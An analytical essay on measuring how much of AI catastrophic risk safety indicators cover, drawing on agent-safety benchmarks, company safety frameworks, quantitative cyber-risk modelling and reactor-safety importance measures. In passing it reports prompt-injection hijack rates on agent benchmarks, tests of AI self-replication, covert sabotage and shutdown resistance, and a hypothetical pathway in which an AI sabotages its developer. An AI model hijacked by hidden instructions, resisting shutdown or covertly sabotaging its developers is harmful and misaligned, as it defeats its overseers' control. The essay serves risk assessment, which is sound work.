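AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a payment system, can do damage that a chatbot can't. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 40 benchmarks of agent safety, up from 2 at the end of 2023. Some of them fill gaps that Prandi and colleagues found in the general exams. RepliBench, for instance, has 86 tasks on self-replication, and others test for covert sabotage or resistance to shutdown. The zeros in *Bench-2-CoP* therefore apply only to the six benchmarks it covered.

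Li and colleagues recorded which of ten risks each benchmark mainly addresses. Nine benchmarks address risks from several agents interacting, more than any other risk. They cover agents that collude, leak private information to one another or follow a group member that an attacker has taken over. But all nine test agents in an isolated environment with a limited set of tools, and none tests how one agent's failure might cascade through a system of agents that people are using.

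Pathway D in the invented example, in which deployed agents fail simultaneously, resembles that missing case. An auditor who counted benchmarks by category would put D in the best-covered category, even if none of the nine tests could have given warning of it.

The same thing happens with the seven benchmarks for agents' memory. Most test whether an attacker can plant false information there. None tests whether an agent forgets a safety instruction when it summarises its own history to save space. Li and colleagues cite real incidents in which agents did this and then took destructive actions, with no attacker involved.

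None of the 40 benchmarks has robustness as its main subject, although seven touch on it. Robustness here includes whether an agent behaves consistently when a user words the same request differently. Only two benchmarks weight failures by severity. Li and colleagues point out that in the others, sending an unnecessary notification can count the same as transferring $10,000 to the wrong account.

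Li and colleagues also ran twelve models on four of the benchmarks and found no sign that the benchmarks ranked the models in a similar order. Agreement was 0.10 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. Some disagreement is reasonable, because a model can be good at refusing a criminal's request but bad at ignoring malicious instructions hidden in a web page.

AgentDojo and InjecAgent both test whether hidden instructions can hijack an agent. The attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 100% of the time on AgentDojo and 0% of the time on InjecAgent. The gap is too large to be due to chance, given 250 cases on AgentDojo and 50 on InjecAgent. A company could run either benchmark and truthfully report that it had tested for hijacking, but only AgentDojo would have given it cause for concern.

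### How companies choose what to track

Companies don't have to follow anyone else's list of risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies. Nine monitored two to four areas of risk, usually from among weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control. Google DeepMind was the only one to cover all four.

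Most companies gave little or no explanation for leaving an area out. Cohere did give a reason for excluding nuclear and radiological risks and self-replication, which was that research into their likelihood was not mature enough. But a risk can be large even when the research on it is poor.

Stelling and colleagues scored published documents, and a company may do more or less than its documents say. They assessed an Anthropic policy that the company replaced in February 2026. Their organisation, SaferAI, had helped write the framework of G42, one of the twelve companies.

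OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has unusually clear rules for choosing which capabilities the company tracks most closely. A capability qualifies if the risk it creates meets five criteria. The risk must be plausible, with an identifiable route from the capability to the harm. It must be measurable, so that OpenAI can build or adopt tests that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". It must be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must be new, meaning nobody could cause it in the same way, or as cheaply, without frontier AI. And it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

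Three areas currently qualify: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI still uses the framework. In August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, the framework's top level, in an upcoming model called Astra.

There is a reasonable case for requiring a risk to be measurable, since the framework depends on capability thresholds and nobody can tell when a model crosses a threshold they can't measure. But the requirement makes the choice of categories depend partly on how good the tests are. The clearest example is nuclear weapons, which OpenAI moved off the tracked list in 2025, partly because of physical obstacles such as obtaining the material. Another reason, unrelated to the size of the risk, was that nobody can fully study the subject without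 access to classified information.

To address this, OpenAI keeps a second list of "research categories", which it studies but does not yet track as closely. The list includes nuclear and radiological weapons, self-replication and the ability to undermine safeguards. This is much better than dropping them, although a research category may have no threshold at which OpenAI would halt a release.

The invented example shows how much the rules can matter. Judged on dollar damage alone, only C and E meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Suppose a company has a good test for the biological help that C requires but no test yet for E. It would track only C and cover $2.0 billion of the $5.0 billion in expected harm, or 40%. The analyst's three indicators also cover 40%, but they share no pathways with the company's. Above the $100 billion limit, the company covers 67% of the expected harm and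 the analyst covers none.

That company could also accurately report that it has tests for 100% of its tracked categories, because it only tracks what it can test. The figure would stay at 100% even if E became ten times as likely.

OpenAI needs some idea of how a harm might happen before it can call a risk plausible or severe, but it develops and maintains a detailed threat model, with thresholds, for each category it has already decided to track. If it leaves a category out too early, nobody does the detailed work that might have shown the category belonged on the list. OpenAI has also promised to develop threat models for its research categories, which reduces this danger, but not for risks that are on neither list.

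Outsiders can't easily check whether the excluded risks are smaller. Stelling and colleagues found that no company published scores for the probability and severity of the scenarios it had modelled. None of the twelve companies scored above 10% for having a process to discover new kinds of risk. An early test version of OpenAI's framework had included a workstream for "unknown unknowns".

The list of tracked risks can change without any new estimate of the risk. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list in April 2025 because it did not fit the definition of severe harm. The company said that it would keep investigating misuse such as influence operations, and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. Fortune (2025) reported that experts were split over the new framework as a whole, with some praising its clearer risk categories.

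A year later, manipulation was again on a list, as one of the four risks in the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) describes as a way to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements. In line with California's law, this framework sets a much lower threshold for severe harm than the Preparedness Framework does, so all five of the invented pathways would qualify as severe. OpenAI now estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks, but it calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

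### Published lists of pathways

A category such as "loss of control" can contain many pathways, and a few developers have begun to write them down. In 2025 Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models. It defined sabotage as harmful actions a model takes on its own initiative that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Sabotage in this sense is roughly pathway E in the invented example.

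The report sets out nine specific pathways, according to METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic first gave general reasons why most of the prominent pathways were unlikely to lead to disaster. It did not consider those reasons sufficient alone, so it also analysed the most prominent pathways one at a time. A list like this is more useful to an auditor than a category heading, because the auditor can ask what would give warning of each pathway.

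METR (2025) reviewed the argument with access to an unredacted draft. It agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from these models was low, though it disagreed with parts of the reasoning and recommended further tests. Its agreement is meaningful because it saw evidence that the public did not. But agreeing that the total risk is low is different from estimating how much of it the nine pathways contain, and that estimate matters more as models become more capable.

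METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examines a follow-up report on Claude Opus 4.6 and finds that it presents the evidence clearly on the whole but would benefit from more analysis in some places. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gives its own assessment of the risk from misaligned agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

Outside review doesn't always cover the whole list of risks. When Anthropic published a broader risk report in February 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI that automates research and development. According to thezvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's August report is organised by type of risk and by threat model, and the trust with the power to request an outside review of it had not done so.

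Reviewing one section in depth is a sensible use of a small team's time, but the team can't tell from it whether the risks are in the right proportion to one another. In the invented example, even a perfect list of sabotage pathways would account for only $1.0 billion of the $5.0 billion.

### From a gap to a limit on coverage

Auditors who examined the invented analyst's indicators would report tests for A, B and D and none for C and E. Their report would be the same if C were ten times less likely, which would raise risk-weighted coverage to 63%, or ten times more likely, which would lower it to 9%.

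A rough comparison can narrow that range without a full set of estimates. Suppose a few specialists agree that C, which is a gap in coverage, carries at least as much expected harm as the covered pathways A, B and D combined. If they are right, coverage is at most 50%, however much harm E adds.

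## How analysts weigh pathways by probability and severity

Comparing two or three pathways can bound coverage, but calculating it requires a weight for every pathway on the list. Companies' published thresholds don't supply those weights. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compared the thresholds for cyber risk and found that they generally contain no explicit probabilities. Many depend on words such as "meaningful" or "significant", which readers could apply quite differently.

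The most detailed attempt to put numbers on such risks comes from SaferAI, a research organisation. Murray and colleagues describe its method in six steps:

1. Choose scenarios. The analysts list kinds of attacker, target and attack, combine them, and pick a few combinations to model.
2. Break each scenario into four numbers: how many attackers try it, how many attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does.
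3. Estimate the four numbers for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI. This is the baseline.
4. Pick benchmarks that could indicate how much AI changes each number.
5. Ask experts what each number would become if a model reached a given score.
6. Combine the answers by simulation into a range for the yearly harm.

### From four numbers to a weight

A scenario's weight is the product of its four numbers:

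expected harm a year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

In a hypothetical case, 100 attackers make ten attempts each, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $200,000, so the expected harm is $10 million. If AI raises all four numbers by half, the expected harm rises to about $51 million, roughly five times as much. The increase is the *uplift*, the risk that AI adds to the risk that would exist without it.

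The chance of success takes the most work to estimate. Analysts multiply the chances of completing each step, as in an event tree, but some steps can be completed by more than one route. If one route works 30% of the time and another 20%, an attacker who can try both succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 44%, while one who has to choose succeeds at most 30% of the time. Data thieves may have to choose, because trying to send files out over the network could get them caught before an insider can carry the files out on a USB stick.

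Such calculations normally include a "leak", a small probability that the attacker succeeds by a route nobody has modelled. A 10% leak would raise the 44% to about 50%. Murray and colleagues set the leak to zero for simplicity but acknowledge that they haven't included every route.

The baseline comes mainly from incident records and case studies, which a specialist then reviews. To test whether a reviewer would notice mistakes, the team altered three of the 12 probabilities in one model, along with the reasons given for them, and sent it to a cybersecurity expert. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, although the test involved only one expert and one model.

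Incident records can't show what a more capable model would do, so analysts use *expert elicitation*, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from specialists. The experts look at a benchmark task and assume it is the hardest one a model can solve. They then estimate, for instance, how likely a criminal group with that model would be to develop a certain kind of malware. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. The group discusses the results, and everyone estimates again.

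For the simulation, analysts fit a probability distribution to each answer. A computer then picks an expert at random, draws one value from each of that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values. After many repetitions, the results form a range for the average yearly harm.

### What pruning does to coverage

Five grades of attacker, 16 infrastructure sectors and seven types of attack give 560 combinations. The grades run from OC1, a hobbyist, to OC5, a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. Modelling a single scenario can take experts up to a month of part-time work, so modelling all 560 would be impractical. Murray and colleagues narrowed the list by considering past incidents, plausibility and whether AI would improve attacks, make them more frequent or enable new ones. This ruled out, for example, hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence sites. Murray, Quarks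 and colleagues (2025) applied the method in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* and ended up with nine scenarios.

Each of the nine scenarios represents a group of sectors, so nine out of 560 is a broader selection than it sounds. Six concern targets with money or valuable data, such as banks and hospitals. Two concern energy, water and other industrial systems, and one concerns espionage against governments and defence firms. None concerns transport or emergency services, although the team had identified these as a separate group of targets. They also omit top-priority state operations to sabotage infrastructure, which could be among the most damaging attacks.

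Analysts who favor common attacks are selecting for probability instead of expected harm, so they can leave a rare but enormously damaging attack off the list. In the invented five-pathway example, an analyst who kept only pathways with clear precedents might keep just A (attacks on infrastructure) and B (mass fraud). The analyst's indicators would then cover 100% of the list instead of 40%.

Removing implausible attacks is also riskier here than for ordinary crime, because AI might enable hobbyists to do what only states can do now. The method handles this case badly because it multiplies a baseline number of attackers. If no hobbyist currently attacks uranium plants, that baseline is zero, and the estimate stays at zero whatever the multiplier.

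Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their selection favours familiar attacks. They argue that this may be justified over 12 months, because new kinds of attack are probably a fairly small part of the risk in that time. This is plausible if risk means the number of attacks, but less so if it means expected harm, because a single new kind of attack could account for most of the harm. They wrote in December 2025, so those 12 months are nearly over.

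### Nine models of cyberattack

The table gives the estimated effect of AI on expected harm in each scenario, compared with the baseline. The estimates assume that attackers have unrestricted use of the best AI of October 2025, which could solve about 55% of the tasks in one of the two benchmarks and 12.5% in the other.

| Scenario | Attacker | Expected harm with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and email fraud | OC1 | Higher (largest rise) |
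| Data theft using bought passwords | OC2 | Higher |
| Stealing and selling access to networks | OC2 | Higher |
| Flooding a service with traffic | OC3 | Higher |
| Ransomware against a small firm | OC3 | Higher |
| Ransomware against a large firm | OC3 | Lower |
| Sabotage of a small infrastructure site | OC4 | Higher |
| Sabotage of a large infrastructure site | OC4 | Higher |
| Espionage | OC5 | Lower |

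Expected harm rises in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimates are significantly higher still for AI that can solve every task in the benchmarks. Models have improved a lot since October 2025, so those higher estimates may now be more accurate. But the seven-in-nine proportion is weak evidence about cyberattacks in general, because Murray and colleagues included only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference.

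The analysts divided each attack into tactics from MITRE's ATT&CK list to see which stages gain most from AI. Their summary lists three: getting into a network, running malicious code, and carrying out the final damage. The detailed results add moving between machines and gaining higher permissions. The gains vary a lot between scenarios, and in some the estimated chance of getting into a network fell.

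The analysts used logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition, to divide a rise in expected harm among its causes. If AI doubled the number of attackers and quadrupled their chance of success, expected harm would rise eightfold, and this method would attribute a third of the rise to the extra attackers (log 2 ÷ log 8). The largest contributor varied, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker.

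The weights are less well supported than their detail suggests, because human experts estimated the uplift for only one scenario, ransomware against small firms. The team approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. A full set was 50 estimates per person, with ten numbers at each of five levels of AI capability. For the other scenarios, the team prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different experts, and one human specialist checked the results for implausible values.

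Harm fell in two scenarios. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, which is possible. But they also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which may partly explain the falls. A baseline with a long tail of very high values has a high average, so cutting off the tail lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same. The same effect may have made some of the rises too small.

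The benchmarks are another weak point. Cybench consists of 40 hacking puzzles and BountyBench of 40 real software flaws, and neither tests the ability to deceive people, which is the skill phishing most depends on. The exercise therefore gives phishing a weight without an indicator that measures this skill, and the estimates for phishing, the scenario with the largest rise, are extrapolated from other skills.

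Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They think the results can help with comparisons, such as deciding which risks to tackle first. They published the figures partly so that experts could see exactly where they disagree. Their models leave out new defences that people might adopt in response to AI.

### When the estimators disagree

Human and simulated experts can be compared directly on ransomware against small firms. Their probabilities differed by 6% on average, but the simulated experts often gave lower estimates, by as much as 70%, for quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers. Multiplying the estimates makes these gaps much larger. If estimates of attackers, attempts and damage are each 70% lower, the total is 37 times lower, since 0.3³ is 0.027. In some cases, the two groups' estimates of the rise in total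 risk differed by more than tenfold.

The humans also disagreed with one another, especially about quantities, and they disagreed more when the benchmark tasks were harder. In their simulated results, the average was higher than at least three-quarters of the outcomes, so a minority of very high values largely determined it.

Some experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, which is reasonable because disagreement from colleagues is a reason for doubt. Others hardly widened theirs. The correlation between the width of an expert's ranges and their distance from the group's average ran from 0.08 to 0.8. One expert estimated harm-related activity with AI at a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline.

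Coverage is a ratio, so an error that scales every weight equally doesn't affect it. If all five weights in the invented example were ten times too low, coverage would still be 40%. But if simulated experts put A's weight at a tenth of its true value and human experts got the other four right, coverage would come out at 27%. Because errors that differ between pathways can distort coverage, using the same kind of estimator for every pathway seems safer than mixing them, although the errors may still differ.

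### Bands, networks and conditional forecasts

Analysts who distrust precise probabilities can use bands instead. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) ask assessors to place each pathway in a likelihood band and at one of six levels of severity, from marginal to globally catastrophic. Each likelihood band typically spans a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues say assessors can judge likelihood by multiplying the chance that a capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it exists, and the chance that the misuse causes harm.

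Wisakanto and colleagues favour breadth over depth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. SaferAI gave up some breadth so that experts could make credible estimates. Breadth seems more important for measuring coverage, because leaving out a pathway gives it a weight of zero, which is a worse error than a rough weight that may be several times too high or too low.

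Rough weights make the coverage estimate less precise. Suppose the analyst in the five-pathway example knows only a range for each pathway's expected harm, with the highest value ten times the lowest and the original figure in the middle. If every covered pathway is at the bottom of its range and every uncovered one is at the top, coverage is 6%. In the reverse case, it is 87%. The errors are unlikely to line up this way, but the ranges alone don't rule out either result.

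Jackson and colleagues propose using *Bayesian networks* to judge when a risk has become intolerable. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables, such as how convincing AI-written messages are and how many phishing attacks occur. Arrows show which variables affect which others, and each variable has a probability for each of its possible states. When new evidence arrives about one variable, software recalculates the probabilities for the others. The last variable could be the threshold itself, with states such as "low", "high" and "intolerable".

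They illustrate the idea with phishing. In one study they cite, an automated system researched its targets and wrote to them, and 54% clicked on its links, about the same share as for human experts and far more than the 12% for ordinary phishing. They also cite a fourfold rise in recorded phishing attacks between the second quarters of 2020 and 2025, but this is weaker evidence about AI, because the period began more than two years before the release of ChatGPT and attacks may have grown for other reasons.

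A network can combine such data with expert opinion by treating the opinion as a small sample. For example, an expert might expect 10% of people to click, and the analyst might give that opinion the weight of 20 observations, or 2 clicks out of 20. If 15 of 30 people then click in a trial, the new estimate is 17 out of 50, or 34%. The original opinion matters less as more data comes in. A pathway like C, the engineered pathogen, may never be tested in full, so its estimate would stay close to the experts' original figure.

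Large networks also require many probabilities. In the phishing illustration, the variable for attack volume has four states. If it depended on three other variables with four states each, the analyst would have to supply three probabilities for each of the 64 combinations, or 192 for this variable alone. Jackson and colleagues expect that early networks will be small or medium-sized and address only a few thresholds. Such a network could help a regulator decide whether one risk had passed a limit, but to calculate coverage, an analyst would need results for every pathway in the same unit of harm.

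Conditional forecasts can help analysts find out why experts disagree. Murray and colleagues describe estimates by the researcher Luca Righetti, who supposes that AI adds ten percentage points to the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza. He estimates how much more likely an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist would then become.

This could explain a large disagreement about C. Three experts might agree that C has a yearly probability of 0.01% if AI gives would-be attackers little help and 1% if it gives them a lot. An expert who is sure that AI gives little help would then estimate 0.01%, one who is sure that it gives a lot would estimate 1%, and one who thinks there is a 9% chance that it gives a lot would estimate about 0.1%. They disagree only about how much AI helps, which a study of people working with and without a model could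 help to settle.

### Expected harm or the chance of passing a limit

Laws and company policies often define a catastrophe by a threshold, such as California's 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Murray and colleagues recognise that decision-makers may then want to know the chance of crossing it. US aviation regulators already limit the chance of catastrophe by requiring that failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

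Setting priorities by the chance that harm passes a limit can give very different results from setting them by expected harm. In the five-pathway example, every event costs more than $1 billion. If the pathways are independent, the chance of at least one such event in a year is 22.6%. The table compares the effects of eliminating B, the mass fraud, or C, the pathogen.

| | Chance of passing $1bn in a year | Expected harm a year |
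|---|---|---|
| All five pathways | 22.6% | $5.0bn |
| Without B | 3.3% | $4.4bn |
| Without C | 22.5% | $3.0bn |

Ending the fraud greatly reduces the chance of a loss above $1 billion, but preventing the pandemic barely changes it. A $1 billion limit treats a $3 billion loss the same as a $2,000 billion loss, as a plain count of pathways does, and a higher limit would ignore every loss below it. Someone who wants to set priorities should therefore also look at expected harm, even if the law refers only to a limit.

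Both measures need some way to compare different kinds of harm. The nine cyber models count all harm in dollars, although the modelers acknowledge that cyberattacks can also cause psychological harm and deaths. California's law sets its limit at 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, which implicitly treats the two as equivalent. An xAI policy that Jackson and colleagues examined set its limit at 100 deaths or $1 billion, so an attack that killed 70 people and damaged little property would exceed California's limit but not xAI's.

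Wisakanto and colleagues use severity levels that cover both deaths and financial losses. One example at the third level involves thousands of casualties, and one at the fourth involves losses equivalent to $500 billion. Using shared levels is easier than putting a price on each death, but analysts must still judge which harms are equally bad. Chin also considers emotional harm and loss of autonomy, and maps the pathways without assigning probabilities. This approach avoids doubtful conversions between harms but can't produce a coverage figure.

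It may be better to report coverage separately for each kind of harm. Suppose $1,600 billion of the damage in C represents 160,000 deaths at $10 million each, and the other four pathways kill nobody. Overall coverage is 40% at that value, but it would be 48% at $5 million per death and 30% at $20 million. Separate reporting would show that the indicators cover 59% of the expected financial loss and none of the expected deaths. Those two figures don't depend on the value assigned to a life, and a health ministry would learn far more from them than from the 40%.

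### How far one number can move the answer

The three estimates for C in the conditional forecast have a dramatic effect on coverage. The covered pathways carry $2.0 billion of expected harm a year, and E, the AI system acting against its developer, carries $1.0 billion. If C has a yearly probability p and would cause $2,000 billion in damage, then in billions of dollars

coverage = 2.0 / (3.0 + 2,000p)

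| Yearly probability of C | Expected harm from C | Total expected harm | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $0.2bn | $3.2bn | 62.5% |
| 0.1% | $2.0bn | $5.0bn | 40% |
| 1% | $20bn | $23bn | 8.7% |

One disputed number decides whether the analyst is watching most of the risk or less than a tenth of it.

Coverage also depends on the weights of A and B. If A's weight were ten times lower or higher, coverage would be 27% or 79%, nearly as wide a range as for C. The same changes to B's weight would give 33% or 71%. But the analyst probably knows more about fraud, because it happens often and leaves records. If B's weight is uncertain only by a factor of two, coverage ranges from 36% to 46%. The analyst should therefore vary each weight according to how uncertain it is, rather than changing them all by the same factor.

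Even after averaging the experts' estimates, coverage depends on which average is used. If three experts each give a different one of the three probabilities for C, the mean is 0.37% and coverage is 19%, while the median is 0.1% and coverage is 40%. The mean is the right choice if each expert is equally likely to be correct, because expected harm should include the possibility that the most worried expert is right. SaferAI's simulation takes this approach by drawing on every expert equally often. But one badly mistaken expert can dominate the mean, so it makes sense to publish both coverage figures.

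In a workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues note that two risk models can disagree about the size of a loss and still rank interventions in the same order. They suggest that this agreement may matter more for decisions than absolute accuracy. It does help analysts set priorities, since pathway C has the largest expected harm whether its probability is 0.1% or 1%. But coverage is 40% at the lower probability and 8.7% at the higher one, so agreement on the ranking isn't enough to support a coverage figure.

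The analyst should report coverage as a range and name the number that drives it, as in "about 40%, but anywhere from 9% to 63% depending on the probability of C." It also helps to give the probability of C at which a decision would change. Coverage is exactly half when C has a yearly probability of 0.05%, so someone who only needs to know whether the indicators cover most of the risk can ask experts whether C is less likely than 1 in 2,000 a year. Experts may find that easier to answer than a question about its exact probability.

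Sometimes the analyst can act without settling the experts' dispute about C. If somebody built an indicator for a capability that C requires, the indicators would cover 69% of the listed risk at the lowest of the three probabilities, 80% at the middle one and 96% at the highest. Coverage would be more than two-thirds whichever expert was right.

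## How much risk passes through one capability

An indicator covers every pathway that needs the capability it measures, so its value depends on how much of the expected harm comes from those pathways. To work this out, the analyst in the invented example needs to know which capabilities each pathway requires. Pathway A, the attack on infrastructure, requires an AI to have three: tricking an employee to get into the network, writing exploits to reach the control systems, and working for days without human help. The other pathways require one or two each.

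| Capability | Pathways that need it | Expected harm a year | Share of the $5.0bn total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit writing | A | $1.0bn | 20% |
| Persuasion | A, B | $1.6bn | 32% |
| Long autonomous operation | A, D, E | $2.4bn | 48% |
| Biological help | C | $2.0bn | 40% |
| Agent unreliability | D | $0.4bn | 8% |
| Covert sabotage | E | $1.0bn | 20% |

The analyst's imitation test measures a form of persuasion, and the test of how well agents pass work to one another measures a form of unreliability. Unreliability is a weakness rather than a capability, but the arithmetic is the same because D can't happen without it. The analyst has no test of long autonomous operation, although 48% of the expected harm depends on it, more than the three existing indicators cover together.

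### Two measures from reactor safety

Reactor engineers call this share *Fussell–Vesely importance*. The NRC's *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* defines it as an event's fractional contribution to the calculated risk, which analysts find by setting the event's probability to zero and seeing how far the risk falls. In terms of cut sets,

Fussell–Vesely share = risk of all cut sets containing the element / total risk

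Each pathway in the example works like one cut set, since it needs all of its capabilities at once.

The two definitions can give different answers. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip (1981), in *On the Relation of Various Reliability Measures to Each Other*, describe Fussell's measure as the chance, once a system has failed, that at least one of the failed cut sets contains the part. If two cut sets fail together, repairing a part that belongs to only one of them won't restart the system, but Fussell's measure still counts the part. They add that cut sets hardly ever fail together in safety systems, so the two definitions give virtually the same answer there. Such joint failures may be more common in AI-aided crime, where thieves could use an exploit and a cloned voice in the same theft.

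*Risk achievement worth* is the factor by which the risk would rise if a part were certain to fail. The earlier example of a reactor with two pumps and one valve shows how it differs from the Fussell–Vesely share. Suppose the valve has a 0.01% chance of failing and each pump, independently, has a 3% chance. The pumps then fail together 0.09% of the time, and the water stops about 0.1% of the time.

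| Part | Fussell–Vesely share | Risk achievement worth |
|---|---|---|
| Valve | 10% | 1,000 |
| Each pump | 90% | 30 |

The valve adds little to the risk because it is so reliable, but the plant depends heavily on it staying reliable. In *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983) proposed risk achievement worth for deciding which features to maintain most carefully, and risk reduction worth for deciding what to improve. Risk reduction worth ranks parts in the same order as the Fussell–Vesely share.

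Risk achievement worth shows the factor by which the risk from AI would grow if models were certain to have a capability. Exploit writing and covert sabotage both have a share of 20%. But suppose models can already write the exploits that A needs, while there is only a 10% chance that any model can sabotage its developer covertly, and a 2% chance a year that such a model would cause the disaster in E. If a model were certain to be capable of covert sabotage, E's yearly probability would rise from 0.2% to 2%, its expected harm from $1 billion to $10 billion, and the total from $5 billion to $14 billion. Covert sabotage therefore has a risk achievement worth of 2.8, while exploit writing has one of 1, because models already have that capability. The measure is useful for early warning, but it ignores how likely a capability is to arrive, and splitting E's probability in two adds another guess.

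Both measures have limits even for reactors. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000) warned that a group of parts can matter even if no single member does. Ten narrow biological skills, for example, might each carry only 4% of the risk but together make up C's 40%. The committee also warned that an incomplete risk model distorts the results. If the analyst had left C off the list, the share for long autonomous operation would be 80% instead of 48%.

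The cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary too. As an illustration, the committee counted a part as highly significant if its Fussell–Vesely share was above 10%, among other tests. Five of the six capabilities in the example would exceed 10%, so this cut-off would barely narrow the choice.

### Dividing shared credit

The six shares add up to 168% because a pathway that needs several capabilities counts once for each. The total includes pathway A's 20% three times, and D's 8% and E's 20% twice each. Adding the shares of monitored capabilities can therefore overstate coverage. The analyst's three monitored capabilities have shares of 20%, 32% and 8%, which add up to 60%, but this counts A twice, so coverage is 40%.

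Someone who needs shares that add up to 100%, perhaps to divide a research budget, can use *Shapley values*, which come from game theory. Imagine the capabilities arriving one at a time in random order. Each gets credit for the expected harm that becomes possible when it arrives, and its Shapley value is its average credit over every order. For capability i,

φᵢ = Σ [s!(n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ i) − v(S)]

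Here n is the number of capabilities, S is a set of s capabilities that arrived before i, and v(S) is the expected harm on pathways that need no capabilities outside S. The sum runs over every possible S.

Under the formula, each of the three capabilities that A needs gets a third of A's $1.0 billion, because each arrives last of the three in a third of the orders. D and E each need two capabilities, which split the harm equally. Persuasion gets all of B's harm, and biological help gets all of C's.

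| Capability | Fussell–Vesely share | Shapley value | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit writing | 20% | $0.33bn | 6.7% |
| Persuasion | 32% | $0.93bn | 18.7% |
| Long autonomous operation | 48% | $1.03bn | 20.7% |
| Biological help | 40% | $2.00bn | 40.0% |
| Agent unreliability | 8% | $0.20bn | 4.0% |
| Covert sabotage | 20% | $0.50bn | 10.0% |
| Total | 168% | $5.0bn | 100% |

Biological help now ranks first by Shapley share because no other capability shares its pathway. But the Shapley share is a poor guide to how much of the expected harm an indicator covers. A test of long autonomous operation would cover 48% of it, although that capability's Shapley share is 20.7%.

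Shapley values also depend on how finely the analyst divides the capabilities. Suppose the analyst splits persuasion into two capabilities, imitating a voice and holding a conversation, and A and B each require both. The pair now gets half of A's risk instead of a third, which raises the combined Shapley share from 18.7% to 22%. The Fussell–Vesely share stays at 32% for each of the two and for the pair.

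Another weakness of the Shapley value is that it treats every order as equally likely. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip compare it with a reliability measure, the chance that a given part's failure is the one that brings the system down. They show that the two are equal if parts fail independently and interchangeably and are never repaired, but can differ if parts are repaired. One of their examples has the same structure as the earlier fraud tree, in which a theft needs a missing check and either of two ways in. The Shapley value gives the missing check two-thirds of the credit. With repairs, the reliability measure gives it between a half, when the parts are rarely broken, and nearly all, when they are broken most of the time.

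The order in which AI capabilities arrive isn't random either. If long autonomous operation is the only capability A, D and E need that models still lack, all $2.4 billion of expected harm arrives with it. An analyst who wants early warning should look at which capability is still missing, which neither of the two shares in the table shows.

### Risk avoided and uplift

To calculate a Fussell–Vesely share, the analyst removes one element and assumes everything else stays the same. That assumption is reasonable for a valve, but attackers who lose one tool will look for another. Suppose attacks like A, which now cost $1.0 billion a year, would cost $0.9 billion if one company stopped its models from writing exploits, $0.7 billion if no AI could write them, and $0.4 billion if there were no AI at all.

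| Quantity | Calculation | Amount a year |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that passes through exploit writing | All of A | $1.0bn |
| Risk avoided if one company withholds it | 1.0 − 0.9 | $0.1bn |
| Risk avoided if no AI has it | 1.0 − 0.7 | $0.3bn |
| Uplift from AI as a whole | 1.0 − 0.4 | $0.6bn |

People often confuse these quantities. A company deciding whether to block requests for exploits needs the second figure, and would overestimate the benefit tenfold if it used the first. The uplift is larger than the benefit of removing exploit writing everywhere, because attackers could still use AI for persuasion and long autonomous work. Murray and colleagues make the related point that a capability may cause little concern alone but more when combined with another.

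Coverage also depends on how much of the harm would happen without AI. If the analyst counts only the harm that AI adds, pathway A counts for $0.6 billion instead of $1.0 billion. If the harm from the other four pathways is entirely due to AI, coverage falls from 40% to 35% ($1.6 billion out of $4.6 billion).

Substitution matters much less for pathways D and E, because nobody is trying to cause the harm. If a model can't covertly sabotage its developer, no criminal will look for another model that can. The risk that passes through a capability in these pathways is therefore close to the risk that removing the capability would avoid.

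### What attackers can use instead

Older tools and human skill can substitute for some AI capabilities. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) pointed out that, without using advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos, researchers could already find many of the software flaws those models were finding.

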